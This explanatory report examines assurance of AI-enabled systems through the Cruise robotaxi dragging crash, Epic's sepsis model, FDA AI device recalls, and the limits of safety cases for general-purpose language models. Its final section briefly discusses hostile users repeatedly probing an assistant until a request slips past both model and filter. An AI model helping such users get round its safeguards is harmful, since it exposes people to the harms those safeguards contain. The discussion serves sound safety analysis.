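The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved learned components. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from two partly redacted reports that Cruise commissioned. A human-driven car hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the driverless Cruise car's lane, 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Braking at once would have avoided contact, but the Cruise car didn't send the braking command until about half a second later, and it struck her at 18.6 mph.

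The car stopped with the woman underneath, then began to pull over a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had mistaken the crash for a sideways collision. The car was meant to clear the lane after some collisions, but it should have stayed where it was after this one. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the car behaved as designed, given the information it had.

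A guard's safety guarantee assumes that the fallback leads to a safe state. Pulling over is usually safe, but not when somebody is under the car, as in the Cruise robotaxi accident. Remote workers connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving.

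Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million miles of ordinary test driving would have had at most a 10 percent chance of revealing it. A staged test with a dummy under the bumper might have revealed it quickly, but only if someone had thought to run one. Koopman reports that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

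Cruise had a software fix ready within a month. But it kept driverless cars on the road until 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits. It also omitted from its first two reports to NHTSA that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

The car may have handled pedestrians before a collision better than this crash suggests. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and in all five the car had acted to avoid it.

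### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted first and tested later

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) and found an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

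Epic disputed the result, and part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise. Later evidence favours the researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three outside studies and finds an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

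Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This is good evidence that revision helped.

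The same study shows why each hospital has to do its own testing. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and the Emory hospitals in Atlanta at 37. At these settings, 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff still faced many false alarms. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

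These studies measured accuracy, not deaths. Nurses and doctors also look for sepsis themselves, so a patient the model missed may still have been treated in time.

### What a study of recalls adds

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database, so its sample includes devices that were never recalled. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 came within a year of clearance.

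Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for year of clearance, medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. This fits the idea that testing finds faults before they reach patients.

But publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which is a reason for caution. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. A recall happens only when somebody notices a fault, so a poor device that nobody monitors would count as a success in this study.

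Lee and colleagues also relied on public summaries, which may omit tests that a manufacturer carried out. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. The association is useful evidence for clinical testing, but it isn't strong enough to estimate how many recalls better testing would have prevented.

### Why accidents cannot prove that an activity is necessary

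| Case | Architecture | Testing before release | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Weak: one sensor, with unprepared pilots as the fallback | A test gave a warning, but the design still relied on pilots | Weak: flights continued after the first crash |
| Cruise | Weak: the fallback moved the car with a person underneath | Weak for what happens after a collision | Quick repair, but a slow and incomplete response |
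| Sepsis model | Relied on hospital staff to catch errors | Weak: outside tests came after wide adoption | A better version, but slow replacement of the old one |
| Recalled AI devices | Not studied | No reported clinical validation for many | 108 of 182 recalls unresolved when the study ended |

People chose the cases in the table because something had gone wrong, and an investigator who looks hard enough at any failure will probably find a weakness. The table therefore does not prove that a system needs all three activities.

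Suppose 600 of 1,000 systems have weak testing, but testing makes no difference and every system has a 1 percent chance of an accident. On average there will be ten accidents, and six of them will involve weak testing. Someone who studied only the accidents might blame weak testing. They would also have to look at the 990 systems that had no accident to learn whether testing matters.

Several weaknesses at once make it even harder to assign blame. The Cruise car might not have dragged the pedestrian if it had braked earlier, waited for a remote worker, or had a safety driver on board. If any one of these would have prevented the dragging, none was strictly necessary. The Uber crash in Tempe raises the same difficulty.

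An accident can disprove the claim that one activity is enough. Aviation requires careful checking of code, but that didn't save a Boeing aircraft whose requirements allowed software to push its nose down based on a single sensor. Similarly, Waymo's recalls show that monitoring can detect a problem but doesn't guarantee that the first repair will fix it.

### Where less is enough

The calculation does not require a guard if errors do little harm. Suppose the AI with one serious error in 100,000 hours sorts parcels, and its worst error is sending one to the wrong town. A buyer would test it to decide whether it was worth buying, but would have no reason to add an independent emergency system.

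Bloomfield and Rushby use four rough levels of assurance, which correspond to failure rates of about 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹². They think that at modest levels, statistical tests and experience in use can make a plausible case when combined with some analysis of the design. As the possible harm grows, the argument has to rely more on analysis. Where engineers can't analyse a component in enough depth, as with most learned ones, the architecture has to provide the missing assurance.

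They call the allocation of AI applications to these levels speculative, since it depends on how many systems are in use and what harm each could do. A system's level can also change without any change to its software. For example, a hospital might buy a model to plan staffing and later use its scores to decide which patients a doctor sees first. So someone needs to keep checking whether even a low-risk system is still low-risk.

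### When another safeguard costs more than it gives

A guard can introduce new hazards. In the earlier example, its unnecessary emergency stops caused 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. That is small compared with the deaths the guard prevents when the AI makes an unsafe output every 100,000 hours. If the AI improved to one unsafe output every 100 million hours, the unnecessary stops would cause about as many deaths as the guard prevented.

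In principle, this is a good argument for removing guards from very good AI. But the developer would first have to know that the AI was that good, which would take about 300 million hours without an unsafe output. Until then, reducing the guard's false alarms is safer than removing it.

Additional guards also bring diminishing returns. Suppose a guard costs $2,000 and lasts 10,000 hours of driving. In the example, it prevents about one accident for every ten cars, at a cost of $20,000 per accident. A second guard at the same price that stopped nine tenths of the remaining accidents would cost about $16 million per accident prevented. Under the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, the first guard is easy to justify, but the second is debatable. The company might save more lives by spending the money for the second guard on better tests.

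### The harm of waiting

Delay can also cause deaths. A driverless car that is ready now might have half the death rate of human drivers. If a fleet of these cars replaced 100 million hours of human driving in the coming year, about 15 people would die instead of 30. If a regulator insisted on another year of tests first, about 15 more people would die.

That argument depends on knowing that the car is twice as safe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it has an undiscovered fault that makes it ten times deadlier than human drivers. The expected number of deaths is then 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 300, or about 44, which is worse than waiting. The case for early release is therefore strongest for developers who have already done a lot of testing.

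The company could also start with a smaller fleet. If it replaced only 1 million hours of human driving in the first year, the faulty car would be expected to kill three people instead of 300, and engineers would have a chance to find the fault before the fleet grew, but most of the benefit would also arrive later. The reasoning is the same as in bootstrapping, and this approach works only if someone monitors the first cars and is willing to stop them.

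Weak safeguards can cause delays as well. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise suspended its driverless service and cut 24 percent of its workforce. By January 2025 it had stopped operating altogether, though the crash may not have been the only reason. Koopman thinks the company removed its safety drivers too early, for business and publicity reasons.

### General-purpose language models

A driverless car's guard can work without a list of the AI's errors because people can list many of the dangerous situations those errors lead to, such as driving too fast near a pedestrian. A general-purpose language model may be used for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions, so the dangerous situations themselves are too varied to list.

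Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a conventional safety analysis starts with the environment in which a system will operate. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know that environment, or what other safeguards will surround the model. Much of the analysis therefore falls to the companies that build products with the model. These companies can add questions to the usual hazard analysis, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking what would happen if an output were a lie, or were biased or offensive.

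The argument for all three activities carries over fairly well to a narrow product. If a hospital uses a language model to propose drug doses, a conventional program can reject any dose above the limit for the patient's weight. Testers can measure how often the model exceeds the limit, and the hospital can monitor whether that rate changes. The program would still miss a dose of the wrong drug, so staff would have to check for that separately.

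The calculation does not work for an open-ended assistant. It requires a rate of demands, but people may disagree about whether an answer was dangerous. It also requires tests that match real use, and nobody can predict what people will ask. Finally, it assumes that the guard is no worse in the situations where the AI fails, but a hostile user will look for requests that defeat both. If a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000 and the user can try 3,000 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95 percent.

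Developers could respond by planning for the worst uses they can imagine. Bloomfield and Rushby see this approach in the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which concentrate on hostile users and catastrophic harm. They object that nobody explained how the companies had chosen those hazards, and that more ordinary ones, such as poor work by systems that are only just good enough, got too little attention. They found no mention of independent guards or layered defences in the company and government frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on attacking the model to find weaknesses and then adjusting it, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

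Supporters of that approach could argue that a model would stop more harmful answers than a simple filter because it can understand the request, and they may be right. But the protection then depends on the component whose errors it is supposed to contain, and developers have no good way to measure how often it will fail.

For these models, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on resilience, meaning recovery after a failure. That makes periodic revision more important, because many hazards will become known only through use. The strategy is reasonable for reversible harms, such as bad advice that a company can correct. Bloomfield and Rushby do not think it applies directly to irreversible ones, where they would use the same methods to detect near misses early enough to act.
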